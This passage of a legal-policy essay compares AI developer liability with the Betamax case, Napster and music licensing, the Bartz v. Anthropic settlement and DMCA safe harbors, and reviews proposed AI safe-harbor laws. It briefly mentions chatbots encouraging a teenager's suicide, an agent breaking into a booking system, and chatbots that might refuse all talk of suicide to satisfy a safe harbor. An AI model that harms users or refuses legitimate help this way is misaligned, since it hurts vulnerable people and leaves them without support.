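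Congress has not enacted the clause, and the drafts in circulation differ from it. The bipartisan House draft would preempt state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Negligence law applies to everyone and arguably doesn't target AI, so that draft might not preempt injury suits. The Senate draft's duty of care would require developers to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, as Stan reported in September. Many such catastrophes would involve a criminal user, so this duty runs counter to the clause, as does Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act.

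With Democrats taking over Congress in January, the clause seems unlikely to pass by itself. It could still return in a preemption deal, in which developers accept federal safety duties in exchange for protection from state law.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The majority's reasons in 1984 were mostly about copyright. Control over VCR sales would have given the studios a monopoly over a machine they had not invented. They owned well under 10% of television programming, yet their victory would have affected viewers of the rest. A hacked company that collects damages from an AI developer gains no control over who can use AI. Stevens also stressed that Congress creates copyright and that courts should hesitate to expand it. Judges made most tort law themselves, so they have less reason to wait for legislators to expand it.

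The VCR rule is also limited to liability for someone else's wrong. Injured people can sue a developer for its own carelessness without proving that it wanted anyone to get hurt. Developers can still cite the VCR case to argue that courts should be lenient with useful technology, but a judge in a negligence case does not have to follow it.

Another difference is how long the company stays involved. Sony's only contact with Betamax users was at the sale. The majority contrasted this with earlier cases in which courts held dance halls liable for infringing music played on their premises, and a chain store liable for bootleg records sold by a concession it could police. A developer that runs its own model is more like the dance halls than Sony, though one that posts the weights for anyone to download is closer to Sony.

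Cox had ongoing contact with its customers and won anyway, so this difference now matters less for contributory infringement. It could still matter for vicarious infringement, the other kind of secondary copyright liability, which applies when a company profits directly from infringement it could supervise. The appeals court cleared Cox of vicarious infringement because subscribers paid a flat fee whatever they did online. Some AI developers charge by the amount of output, so they earn a little more each time a user generates an infringing copy. That gives copyright owners an argument they lacked against Cox, though courts might consider the extra revenue too small to count.

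The most serious problem for developers may be that a model produces the output itself, whereas a Betamax recorded whatever the broadcaster sent. Stevens distinguished Sony from a film company that lost in 1911 after it made and sold an unauthorized film of *Ben-Hur*, because that company had supplied the work and not just the means of copying it. A developer whose model can draw a cartoon character because it trained on pictures of that character has arguably supplied the work too. If a court finds that the developer made the copy, the developer is directly liable, and neither the Betamax ruling nor *Cox* helps. Disney and Universal, the studios that sued Sony, alleged both direct and secondary infringement when they sued the image generator Midjourney in 2025.

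The rule is no defense at all to the novelist whose books a developer copied for training. No user did that copying.

### The VCR and AI on the six features

The VCR rule could plausibly apply to two kinds of AI misuse, and it fits one of them much better:

| Feature | VCR | User infringes copyright with a model | Criminal hacks a company with a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whose act | The user's | The user's, though the model makes the copy | The user's, with the model's help |
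| Kind of harm | Legal rights, with no proven loss | Legal rights and income | Mostly financial |
| Organized victims | Yes, but many rights holders didn't object | Yes | No |
| Mostly lawful uses | Yes, because time-shifting was fair use | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to pay | Good | Good for large developers | Good for large developers, poor for most criminals |
| Who acted first | Courts | Courts | Neither yet |

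The VCR case looks like a good guide to developers' liability when users infringe copyright, and *Cox* makes it a better one. The main doubt is whether courts will decide that the developer made the copy. When users hack, the most helpful similarities to the VCR are the model's lawful uses and the developer's ability to pay, but neither is a strong reason to expect a similar outcome. Cars also have mostly lawful uses and makers who can pay, yet carmakers are still liable for badly designed brakes.

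## Napster and the route from lawsuits to licensing

Napster, a free program for sharing music, tried the VCR defense in court and lost. The company went bankrupt three years after its launch, but people kept getting music online, and the record labels eventually licensed their music to companies that could pay. AI developers have also begun paying some of the people whose work they copied. It is less clear whether they will keep paying if courts decide training is lawful.

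### How Napster lost

Shawn Fanning, a college student, released Napster in June 1999. Users kept music on their own computers. Napster's servers held an index of who had which song, and the program copied files directly from one user to another. The major labels sued that December. In July 2000 a trial judge ordered Napster to stop users from trading the labels' songs, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court put the order on hold.

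In February 2001 the Ninth Circuit mostly sided with the labels. It rejected Napster's argument that its users were only doing what Betamax owners had done, because Betamax owners recorded shows to watch later at home, while Napster users offered songs to millions of strangers.

Napster also had some lawful uses, such as sharing songs by new bands that wanted the publicity. Because of these uses, the court accepted that it could not infer that Napster knew about infringement just from how the system worked. But the labels had told Napster about more than 12,000 infringing files, and Napster could have removed them from its index. The court also held that the VCR rule does not cover vicarious infringement. Napster could block users, and piracy attracted the audience its future revenue depended on.

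The part of the ruling about knowledge would probably not survive *Cox*. Napster might still lose today, either for vicarious infringement or because it had tailored its service to piracy.

Eight days after the ruling, Napster, which had almost no revenue, offered to settle for $1 billion over five years. The major labels would get $150 million a year, and independent labels and others would share $50 million a year. The combined $200 million was about 1.4% of annual US music sales. The labels turned the offer down.

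The trial judge then ordered Napster to block the songs that the labels listed. Users got around the filters by misspelling titles. By July 2001 Napster said the filters were more than 99% effective, but the judge told it to stay offline until they were 100% effective. The free service never came back, and Napster filed for bankruptcy in June 2002. The software company Roxio bought its name and technology for about $5 million.

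### The suits against Napster's investors

Napster was bankrupt and couldn't pay much in damages, so starting in 2003, labels and music publishers sued two of its funders. The venture capital firm Hummer Winblad had led a $15 million investment in 2000 and made one of its partners Napster's chief executive. Bertelsmann, a German media group that owned one of the major labels, had lent Napster about $85 million. The plaintiffs argued that both funders had controlled Napster and kept its infringement going.

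The judge refused to dismiss the claims, and the defendants settled. Bertelsmann paid Universal $60 million and Warner $110 million, and agreed to pay music publishers up to $130 million. These sums total more than three times what it had lent Napster. No appeals court ruled on whether funding an infringer is enough for liability, so the suits set no clear precedent. They do suggest that if an AI startup went bankrupt, plaintiffs could still sue a richer company that had helped to run it.

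### From iTunes to streaming

File-sharing continued after Napster shut down, because users moved to Grokster and similar programs. The labels' own subscription services, launched in late 2001, were clumsy and sold badly. In April 2003 Apple opened the iTunes store with about 200,000 songs at 99 cents each, licensed from all five major labels, and sold a million in the first week. Spotify started in Europe in 2008 and reached the United States in 2011, with licenses that gave the labels a share of its revenue.

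The labels' trade group, the Recording Industry Association of America, publishes annual sales figures. The inflation adjustment here is approximate.

| Year | Stage | US recorded-music revenue | In 2024 dollars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1999 | Napster launches | $14.6 billion | $27 billion |
| 2003 | iTunes store opens | $11.9 billion | $20 billion |
| 2014 | Downloads falling, streaming growing | $7 billion | $9 billion |
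| 2024 | Streaming dominates | $17.7 billion | $17.7 billion |

The labels won their lawsuit in 2001, but their income kept falling for years. Economists disagree about how much of the fall piracy caused, since stores had also started selling single songs to people who used to buy whole albums. Licensing took more than a decade to turn sales around, and after inflation they are still about a third below their 1999 level.

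### Two closer comparisons for AI training

Napster's users did the copying, whereas an AI developer copies a novelist's books itself. Two other companies also did their own copying, and their cases had opposite outcomes.

In 2000, MP3.com bought tens of thousands of CDs and copied them onto its servers so that customers who owned a CD could listen to it online. A judge ruled that this was not fair use and set damages at $25,000 per CD. MP3.com settled with all five major labels and paid Universal alone $53.4 million.

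Google scanned millions of library books to build a search tool that showed short snippets. Google agreed in 2008 to settle the resulting lawsuits for $125 million, but a judge rejected the deal in 2011. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that the scanning was fair use, so Google owed the authors nothing. AI developers hope courts will reach the same result in their cases.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued the AI developer Anthropic in August 2024. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. It had also bought printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them.

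In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, calling it "exceedingly transformative", and that scanning purchased books was lawful too. But he held that downloading pirated copies to keep in a permanent library was not fair use, even if Anthropic later trained on some of them. He did not rule on the model's outputs because the plaintiffs had not claimed that it gave users copies of their books.

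In July 2025 Alsup let the authors sue over the pirated copies on behalf of other copyright owners, which meant Anthropic could lose far more money. US copyright law lets owners of registered works claim *statutory damages*, an amount within a range set by law, without proving any loss. The usual minimum is $750 per work, and the maximum for willful infringement is $150,000. For the 482,460 works eventually covered, the total would be between $362 million and $72 billion. The two sides agreed to settle in August.

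Anthropic is paying $1.5 billion. Before costs and fees, that is about $3,000 per book, or about $1,500 for a novelist who splits the money evenly with her publisher. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), authors and publishers had claimed 91.3% of the works by April 2026. Owners of only 1,802 works opted out in time.

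Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on July 20, 2026, and cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.56 million (Authors Guild, *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement*, 2026). Two appeals followed in August, but they challenge only those fees (Mealey's, *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic*, 2026). Authors will receive about 70% of their money in a first round, at the end of 2026 at the earliest, and the rest later. Anthropic is paying in installments through September 2027, and an appeal could delay payments further (Pawlak, *Bartz v Anthropic*, 2026).

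In the *Bartz* settlement, class members gave up claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed books but did not grant it a license. They can still sue over its models' output or over anything it did from August 25, 2025 onward. Some objectors asked for a licensing scheme, but the judge replied that this went beyond the settlement. Anthropic said that none of its commercially released models had trained on the two pirate libraries at issue. Anthropic therefore paid for pirating books, and developers could avoid another such payment by buying theirs.

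### The undecided copyright cases

Two days after Alsup's fair use ruling, another judge in the same district ruled for Meta in a similar case, but suggested that better-prepared authors might win. He thought a model could flood the market with competing books and so reduce demand for the originals. This theory, which lawyers call *market dilution*, is probably the most useful idea in either ruling for the novelist.

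The main case to follow now is the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in December 2023. The Times and other publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works and were still waiting for a ruling on fair use in early November, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. If every work qualified for the statutory minimum of $750 per work, a loss would cost OpenAI about $8 billion. The US government backs OpenAI on fair use. The Wikimedia Foundation argued that training was probably lawful but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not.

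In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had trained a legal research tool on material from its competitor Westlaw. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court stressed the case was not about generative AI. The ruling is still bad news for developers whose products compete directly with what they copied.

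Music cases are just as unsettled. Publishers accuse Anthropic of copying the lyrics to 499 songs. The judge seemed open to a fair use defense at a hearing in October 2026 (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*), but nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). A second suit over more than 20,000 songs failed in November, though the publishers can amend their complaint (Law360, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

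The record labels sued two AI music generators, Suno and Udio, in June 2024. Warner has settled with both, and Universal has settled with Udio. Universal and Sony are still suing Suno, and their second suit covers more than 60,000 recordings. On October 30, Suno asked the court to pause that suit until it rules on fair use in the first one, which covers 560 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

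European courts have reached different results. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German collecting society for songwriters, against OpenAI, finding that its models had memorized song lyrics. The same court ruled against Suno in July 2026 over six songs, including "Daddy Cool". Neither judgment is final, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026) on the music site laut.de. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, lost most of its British case against the image generator Stability AI in 2025. Getty had dropped its main claim about training, which had taken place abroad, and the judge found that the model did not store copies of Getty's photos. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. In *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, Pinsent Masons expects the appeal ruling to leave some issues open.

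### What developers pay for

Meanwhile, developers have signed many licenses. The companies rarely confirm the sums. Everything-PR (2026) lists the three largest reported deals, and CJR gives a figure for the Times:

| Owner | Developer | Reported payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News Corp | OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years |
| News Corp | Meta | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years |
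| Reddit | Google | About $60 million a year |
| The New York Times | Amazon | $20–25 million a year |

The Times is licensing its work to Amazon while it sues another developer. *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (Axios, 2025) reports that the license covers training. Some lawsuits have led directly to deals. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha dropped its case against OpenAI in exchange for one.

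Many deals, however, cover uses other than training. OpenAI's agreement with News Corp lets OpenAI display articles in answers to users' questions. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 AI licensing deals, thinks training is becoming a less common part of them (interview in The Media Copilot, *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing*, 2026). Anthropic made its first paid deal with a news publisher, the Associated Press, in the week of the 2026 midterm elections (Ehsan, *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, 2026). The timing suggests that Anthropic wanted current news more than old text to train on.

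A novelist is in a weaker position than a news publisher, because an AI developer needs new articles every day but needs to copy her novel only once. In one of the few known deals for books, the publisher HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 per title in 2024 for a three-year license.

Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, thinks the big licensing deals are slowing down. They haven't stopped, though. Condé Nast's license with Meta became public on November 30, 2026.

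### Why licensing worked

Licensing worked for online music partly because the owners were easy to find. Five companies controlled most popular recordings, so Apple could stock a store after a few negotiations. Books have far more owners, but most can still be found. In *Bartz*, the administrator got notices to people connected with 99.5% of the listed works.

Statutory damages gave copyright owners leverage. Without them, a novelist would have to prove how many sales she lost because one model trained on her book, which might be impossible. But authors who fail to register their books on time cannot claim statutory damages.

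Collecting societies such as GEMA and the American society ASCAP made small licenses practical by selling one license that covers many songwriters' work, then dividing the money according to use. A radio station doesn't have to negotiate with every songwriter it plays. AI companies are starting to license content this way. In November 2026, Yahoo became the first to take a collective license for publishers' content. Deck (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*, explains that payments depend on how much content an AI product uses and whether it credits the publisher.

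A society or label may also keep too much of the money. A musicians' union has sued Warner and Universal over their AI settlement money, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026).

Most importantly, both sides wanted people to keep listening to music online, though the labels wanted someone to pay for it. A license also makes the copying lawful, so there is no longer anything to sue over.

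The price of a license depends on what the developer could do instead. Suppose, with invented figures, that it can buy a used copy of the novel for $10 and scan it, but thinks there is a 20% chance that a higher court will reject Alsup's reasoning and leave it owing $3,000. Using the bought copy has an expected cost of $10 + 0.2 × $3,000 = $610, so the developer should pay up to $610 for a license that removes the risk. If the Supreme Court then confirmed that such training is lawful, the license would be worth only $10. This is why many authors' licensing income depends on fair use remaining in doubt. Publishers who can put new articles behind a paywall depend less on that doubt, because the developer has to come back to them for access.

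### Licensing and bodily injury

The route from lawsuits to licensing doesn't transfer well to injuries. A developer and a future victim can't agree on a price in advance, just as a carmaker and a pedestrian can't. The developer knows who uses its chatbot, but not which teenager will become suicidal. Personal injury law also generally has no statutory damages, so each family must prove its losses and show that the product caused them.

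Licensing is a poor model for AI harm mainly because nobody wants the harm to continue. Apple paid for each song it sold and hoped to sell more. A developer that paid a fixed fee for each suicide would be buying permission to leave a dangerous product unchanged, and no legislature or court is likely to allow that. Settlements with bereaved families compensate them for a past death without making future deaths lawful.

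The closest equivalent to licensing for injuries is a compensation fund. Since 1988, a small US tax on each dose of certain vaccines has paid for a program that compensates people injured by those vaccines, without requiring proof that anyone was careless. As with online music, both sides want the activity to continue, though not the injuries. A tax on AI subscriptions could compensate victims who are unknown in advance. But Congress would have to create it, and someone would have to decide whether a chatbot caused a particular death, which is much harder than checking whether a book is on a list. A flat tax would also give a careful developer no advantage over a careless one.

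### How developers changed their behavior

Copyright claims have changed how developers get their data. Anthropic began buying and scanning books before authors sued it, and the settlement requires it to destroy the pirated files but not its models. Suno started training on licensed music after its deal with Warner (Boisvert, 2026, *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music*). The change may be incomplete, since Universal and Sony allege that Suno found a roundabout way to train its newest models on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*).

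Lawsuits have also affected some AI outputs. Anthropic agreed in early 2025 to keep filters that stop its models from reproducing the publishers' lyrics. In Europe, an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested in November 2026 that Google could be liable when its Gemini model gives infringing answers. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* interprets this as a signal to prevent such copying.

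Licensing does almost nothing for safety. A chatbot trained entirely on licensed books could still encourage a teenager to kill himself, and an agent could still break into a booking system. The developer's license fees would be the same whether its model hurt nobody or thousands of people. But the lyrics filters might help injured users indirectly, because a plaintiff's lawyer could cite them as evidence that developers can control what their models write when they have a reason to.

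### Napster and AI on the six features

| Feature | Napster | Novelist whose books trained a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose act | Users', with the help of Napster's index | The developer's |
| Kind of harm | Legal rights and income | Legal rights and income |
| Organized victims | Yes, through a few large labels | Yes, through publishers and authors' groups |
| Mostly lawful uses | No | Yes |
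| Ability to pay | Poor, though its backers could pay | Good for large developers |
| Who acted first | Courts | Courts |

The novelist is in a better position than the labels were because the developer did the copying itself and can afford to pay. But the labels could get Napster shut down because its users were mostly breaking the law, whereas the judges in the *Bartz* and Meta cases both ruled for the developer on training. Unless a higher court disagrees, developers will probably pay continuing fees mainly to large owners of content they keep needing, and most novelists will get one-off payments for piracy, if anything.

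## The DMCA and safe harbors with conditions

In 1998 Congress passed section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), probably the best-known safe harbor in technology law. Under section 512, internet companies that remove infringing copies when copyright owners complain owe no damages for what their users posted. Legislators have since proposed similar safe harbors for AI developers, who would publish documents, pass an outside review or report accidents in return for protection from some claims.

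### The bargain of 1998

Copyright owners wanted companies that hosted users' material to be liable for it, as publishers are. The companies replied that nobody could check millions of posts the way a magazine editor reads every article before printing it. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, describe section 512 as a compromise that gave the companies protection from liability and gave copyright owners a way to get copies removed without the cost of a lawsuit. Internet users seem to have had less influence. Senator John Ashcroft added their main protection, a right to contest removals, only at the last minute.

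In the DMCA, Congress left courts to decide when a website is liable for its users' infringement, but it protected companies that met certain conditions from most of the consequences of being found liable.

### One notice, step by step

Suppose a fan films himself reading the novelist's whole book aloud and uploads the video to a site that hosts users' videos. The Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* explains what each side can do next:

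1. The novelist sends a notice to the site's registered agent. She names the book, links to the video and states that she believes in good faith that the use is unauthorized. She also declares, under penalty of perjury, that she owns the copyright or acts for the owner. She needs neither a lawyer nor, at this stage, a copyright registration.
2. The site removes the video "expeditiously" and tells the fan.
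3. The fan can send a counter-notice declaring, under penalty of perjury, that he believes the removal was a mistake. He has to give his name and address and agree that a federal court can hear a case against him.
4. If he does, the site puts the video back after 10 to 14 business days, unless the novelist tells it that she has sued him.
5. If the fan keeps uploading other people's books, the site eventually closes his account. The law requires a policy for ending the accounts of "repeat infringers", but it doesn't set a number of strikes.

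The site may ignore the notice, but it then loses its protection for that video. The novelist can sue it for damages, though she still has to prove that it is liable under ordinary copyright law. A site can also lose protection without a notice if it knows about a specific infringing video and leaves it up, or if it profits directly from infringement that it could control. A site with no working policy on repeat infringers loses the safe harbor altogether, as Cox did.

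### Viacom v. YouTube

The biggest test of the bargain began in March 2007, when Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion. Viacom, which owned MTV, Comedy Central and the Paramount film studio, identified 63,497 clips that it said infringed its copyrights. YouTube was two years old, and Google had just bought it for $1.65 billion.

YouTube's managers knew that users were uploading television shows. According to the law firm Fenwick, an adviser to Google had estimated that more than 60% of YouTube's content was "premium" copyrighted material and that the owners had authorized only 10% of it. In 2010 Judge Louis Stanton accepted that a jury could find that YouTube had welcomed the infringing videos. He still ruled for YouTube, because it had swiftly removed specific clips when their owners complained.

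The Second Circuit's *Viacom International, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.* (2012) confirmed that a site doesn't lose its protection by knowing in general that users infringe, because it can promptly remove a video only if it knows which one to remove. But the court revived the case because a jury could find that YouTube had known about particular clips. Internal documents showed that it had left some up "until we get a cease & desist letter". The court also held that deliberately avoiding the facts about a specific infringement can count as knowing about it, although sites don't have to monitor what users upload.

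Viacom had its own problems with evidence. Insurance Journal's *Viacom Settles $1B Copyright Suit Against Google Over YouTube Videos* (2014) recounts Google's claim that Viacom had uploaded some of its own clips as promotion and couldn't tell which videos were unauthorized. Stanton ruled for YouTube again in 2013. The two sides settled in March 2014, days before another appeal hearing. They kept the terms private, but Managing IP's *Google and Viacom settle long-running copyright dispute over YouTube* cites a Reuters source who said no money changed hands.

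### Content ID

YouTube was doing more than section 512 required long before it settled. In 2007 it launched Content ID, a system that compares each new upload with reference files from copyright owners. When the system finds a match, the owner can block the video, track how many people watch it, or leave it up and earn advertising money from it.

The law required none of this, but YouTube had good reasons to do it. Viacom was suing, and other media companies might have followed. YouTube also wanted official music videos and television clips from the companies that were complaining about piracy, and a video that stays up can earn money for both YouTube and the copyright owner.

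YouTube had spent $100 million on Content ID by 2018, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Has Paid Out More Than $3 Billion To Copyright Holders* (2018). Total payments to copyright owners reached $1 billion by 2014, $3 billion by 2018 and more than $12 billion by the end of 2024. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that copyright owners chose to make money from over 90% of that year's claims instead of blocking or tracking the videos. In practice, Content ID works more like the licensing that followed Napster than like notice and takedown.

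The system mostly serves large owners. Only 4,454 of them used it in 2025, yet they accounted for more than 99% of copyright actions on YouTube. A novelist with a few books would probably have to use the ordinary web form, as about 295,000 other copyright owners did.

An AI safe harbor might not lead developers to build anything like Content ID, YouTube's system for finding copyrighted material in uploaded videos. YouTube could run ads on an infringing video and share the revenue with the copyright owner, so it had a financial reason to do more than the law required. Harms such as a teenager's death offer AI developers no similar income, so they may do only what the safe harbor requires.

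### The share of doubtful notices

To study how well notice and takedown works, Urban and colleagues first surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen internet companies and senders of notices. Most of the companies still received few notices and had people review them. Others received so many automated notices that they had automated their responses too, and some had added filters like YouTube's.

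The researchers then took a random sample of more than 1,800 removal requests from a public archive, which held 108 million requests from six months of 2013, almost all sent to Google. They checked each sampled request by hand and found that 28.4% were doubtful. In about one request in 25, the targeted page plainly didn't contain the work the sender had named. Other requests described the work too vaguely or targeted something that might have been fair use.

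A separate sample of more than 1,700 takedown requests to Google Image Search looked worse, with 70.2% doubtful. One person had sent over half of the requests, all on grounds that copyright law doesn't cover. Excluding hers, 36.8% were doubtful.

Some of the "doubtful" requests may have been valid, since a court might have sided with their senders. But the reviewers probably missed some bad requests, because they gave senders the benefit of the doubt when a page had changed or information was missing.

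Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that Google helped pay for the research and that the sample consists mostly of notices to Google. The second objection matters because the 28.4% figure describes requests to one unusual company in 2013, excludes YouTube, and may not hold for other websites. Urban and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and say that no funder influenced their methods or saw the results before publication.

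In TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*, Karaganis said that human senders make even more mistakes on average than automated ones, but that automation has made it hard for anyone to review takedown requests properly.

The right to contest a removal doesn't seem to help much. The two samples showed no use of counter-notices. On YouTube, uploaders disputed only 0.51% of Content ID claims in 2025, but won about two-thirds of those disputes. This suggests that some people accept claims they could have beaten, although the share of all claims that are wrong is probably below two-thirds, because people who dispute a claim probably have stronger cases than those who don't.

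Websites have reason to remove too many videos, because they could owe damages for wrongly keeping one up, while wrongly removing one only annoys a user. AI developers under a similar safe harbor might also be too cautious. If it required chatbots to avoid harmful conversations about suicide, the easiest way to comply might be to refuse to talk about suicide at all, even with a teenager who has nobody else to ask for help.

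### Conditions that people can check

Section 512 works partly because its main condition is easy to check. A copyright owner who asks for a video to be removed can click on the link and see whether it is still there. The condition on repeat infringers is vaguer and has caused more trouble. ICLE, a law and economics think tank, complains that courts have read it so loosely that copyright owners don't get the protection they were supposed to receive in exchange for the safe harbor.

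Removing a video also ends most of the harm, and this part of the DMCA is the hardest to copy for AI injuries. A legislature can require a developer to publish a safety report, and anyone can check whether the developer has done so. But publishing a report doesn't undo a user's injury, and a developer could publish an honest, detailed report about a dangerous model.

Notice and takedown doesn't suit AI copyright disputes either. A site can delete one video, but a developer usually can't delete one novel from a trained model without retraining it. The developer can filter the model's answers instead. Section 512 probably doesn't protect developers from claims over what their models write, because its hosting rule covers material that a site stores at a user's direction.

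### The threat outside the safe harbor

Websites accept the DMCA's conditions because the alternative could be much worse. Companies told Urban and colleagues that statutory damages could easily sink them.

The 2026 *Cox* ruling greatly weakened that threat, because knowing about infringement is no longer enough to make a company liable for it. If a site full of ordinary home videos ignored the novelist's notice, it would lose the safe harbor but could still beat a claim for contributory infringement. She could also sue for vicarious or direct infringement, but those claims may be harder to prove.

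Google, at least, has kept removing links since *Cox*. Van der Sar, in *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*, found that senders reported another 3.4 billion web addresses to Google Search between early May and late November 2026, and that Google removed 2.18 billion of them. Google may have continued because it has licensing deals to protect, because European law is stricter, or because Congress might respond to a sudden stop with a harsher statute. A small site with no licensing deals and few European users has less reason to cooperate.

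Injured people can already sue AI developers for negligence, but few courts have ruled on how careful a developer has to be. A developer that expects to win most of these suits won't do much to qualify for a safe harbor, so a legislature that wants strict conditions may first have to make liability outside it more certain.

### Keeping the conditions current

Congress wrote section 512 for people who would find infringing copies and complain about them one at a time. According to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*, Google handled 250,000 takedown notices a year fifteen years ago and more than five billion removal requests in 2025. By November 2026, 54% of the addresses that senders reported weren't in Google's search index. Those requests may still be useful, because Google blocks such pages in advance.

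Congress tried to plan for new technology in Section 512, which requires websites to accommodate "standard technical measures" for protecting copyrighted work, but only if copyright owners and internet companies develop them by broad agreement. The two groups have never agreed on any. ICLE favored a bill that would have let the Library of Congress develop such measures, but Congress didn't pass it. In 2020 the Copyright Office concluded that Section 512's balance had tilted against copyright owners, and Congress has not rewritten the section since.

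AI has changed much faster than video hosting did. Safety tests that look demanding when a legislature writes them into law could be trivial two years later. Someone will therefore need the power to revise the conditions of an AI safe harbor, which raises the question of whom to trust with it.

### Safe harbors for AI

Five laws and proposals offer AI companies protection on conditions. Only the Texas law is clearly in force.

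| Law or proposal | Condition | Protection | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RISE Act, US Senate | Publish the model's specifications and known weaknesses, and keep them current | Immunity from civil suits over errors when professionals use the model for clients | In committee since June 2025 |
| SB 813, California | Get certified by a private body that the state has approved | A defense in suits over injury or property damage | Stalled in 2025; appears to have died with the legislative session |
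| Responsible AI Governance Act, Texas | Follow a recognized risk framework and find the violation through an internal review | A defense against penalties under the same act | In force since January 2026 |
| SB 3444, Illinois | Publish safety and transparency reports, and don't cause the harm intentionally or recklessly | No liability for "critical harms" | Does not appear to have passed |
| White House recommendation | Report critical incidents | Limits on action by federal agencies for at least 12 months | Advice to agencies, not a rule |

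#### The RISE Act

Suppose an AI tool misses a tumor on a scan, and the doctor misses it too. Under Senator Cynthia Lummis's bill, the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer, as long as the developer had published the required documents and had not been reckless. Developers would have 30 days to update the documents after releasing a new version or discovering a new way the model fails.

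The best argument for the bill is that doctors can't use a tool carefully unless they know where it fails. Without protection, a developer's lawyers might advise it to say little, because a patient could use any admitted flaw against it at trial. But the bill would also remove a reason to fix the flaws. A developer could disclose that its model often misses small tumors, change nothing, and leave doctors to pay for the mistakes. It could also keep its documents secret and accept the ordinary risk of lawsuits.

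The bill would not cover a teenager using a chatbot at home, because no professional is involved. It will expire when this Congress ends in January, and Lummis, who did not seek reelection, will also leave the Senate then.

#### California's SB 813

Under State Senator Jerry McNerney's bill, the attorney general would have approved private organizations to set safety standards and certify the developers that met them. An early draft gave certified developers a full defense in court, while a later one had courts presume that they had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

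Supporters argued that expert bodies could revise their standards much faster than a legislature, which would address the updating problem in section 512. Critics worried that developers would choose the most lenient certifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks similarly paid credit-rating agencies to grade the banks' own mortgage securities. The state could have withdrawn a lenient certifier's approval, but it might not have noticed the problem until people got hurt.

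The later draft seems better for victims because a family could still win by showing that the developer hid test results from its certifier. A full defense might have ended the case as soon as the developer produced its certificate.

#### The Texas defense

The Texas act bans developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, such as deliberately encouraging people to harm themselves. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $200,000 per violation. A company can defend itself by showing that it discovered the violation through its own review while substantially following a recognized framework, such as the AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

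The act refers to the most recent version of the NIST document, so the condition can change without a new vote in Texas. The act also gives small companies a known standard to follow. But the framework mostly describes how to manage risks and doesn't set a safety level that a model has to meet, so a company could hold the right meetings, keep good records and still release a bad product.

The defense applies only to cases under this act, which makes the Texas law much narrower than the term "safe harbor" suggests. A family can still sue a chatbot company for negligence in Texas, though the company may cite its use of the framework as evidence of reasonable care.

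#### The Illinois bill

SB 3444 would have gone much further. A developer that had published its safety and transparency reports would not have been liable for critical harms unless it had acted intentionally or recklessly. The bill defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, including harm from a biological weapon that a criminal used a model to make. In April 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI supported the bill and that Anthropic opposed it.

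OpenAI said it backed approaches like this one because they focus on the most serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Supporters can also argue that one disaster could bankrupt a developer whose model is useful to millions, and that published reports would help outsiders spot dangers early.

The critics have the better argument. The bill would have replaced negligence with a much weaker rule for the largest harms, where a little extra care does the most good. A developer that carelessly skipped a test for biological weapons could have escaped liability for 100 deaths while remaining liable for one. The condition was also easy to meet, since a developer would only have had to publish reports it might well have written anyway.

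#### The White House recommendation

In October 2026 the White House's AI task force warned developers that they had to report and resolve security incidents or face unspecified consequences. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that on November 12 the task force advised federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for cyber incidents, hoping that more companies would report them. The account comes from one unnamed official, and the exact terms are not public.

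Aviation offers a good precedent for a safe harbor that depends on reporting. Since the 1970s, American pilots who promptly report an accidental rule violation to a NASA program have usually avoided a penalty, though the program doesn't protect them if they committed a crime or caused an accident. Regulators have learned about many near misses this way. AI companies likewise know about failures that no outsider would discover.

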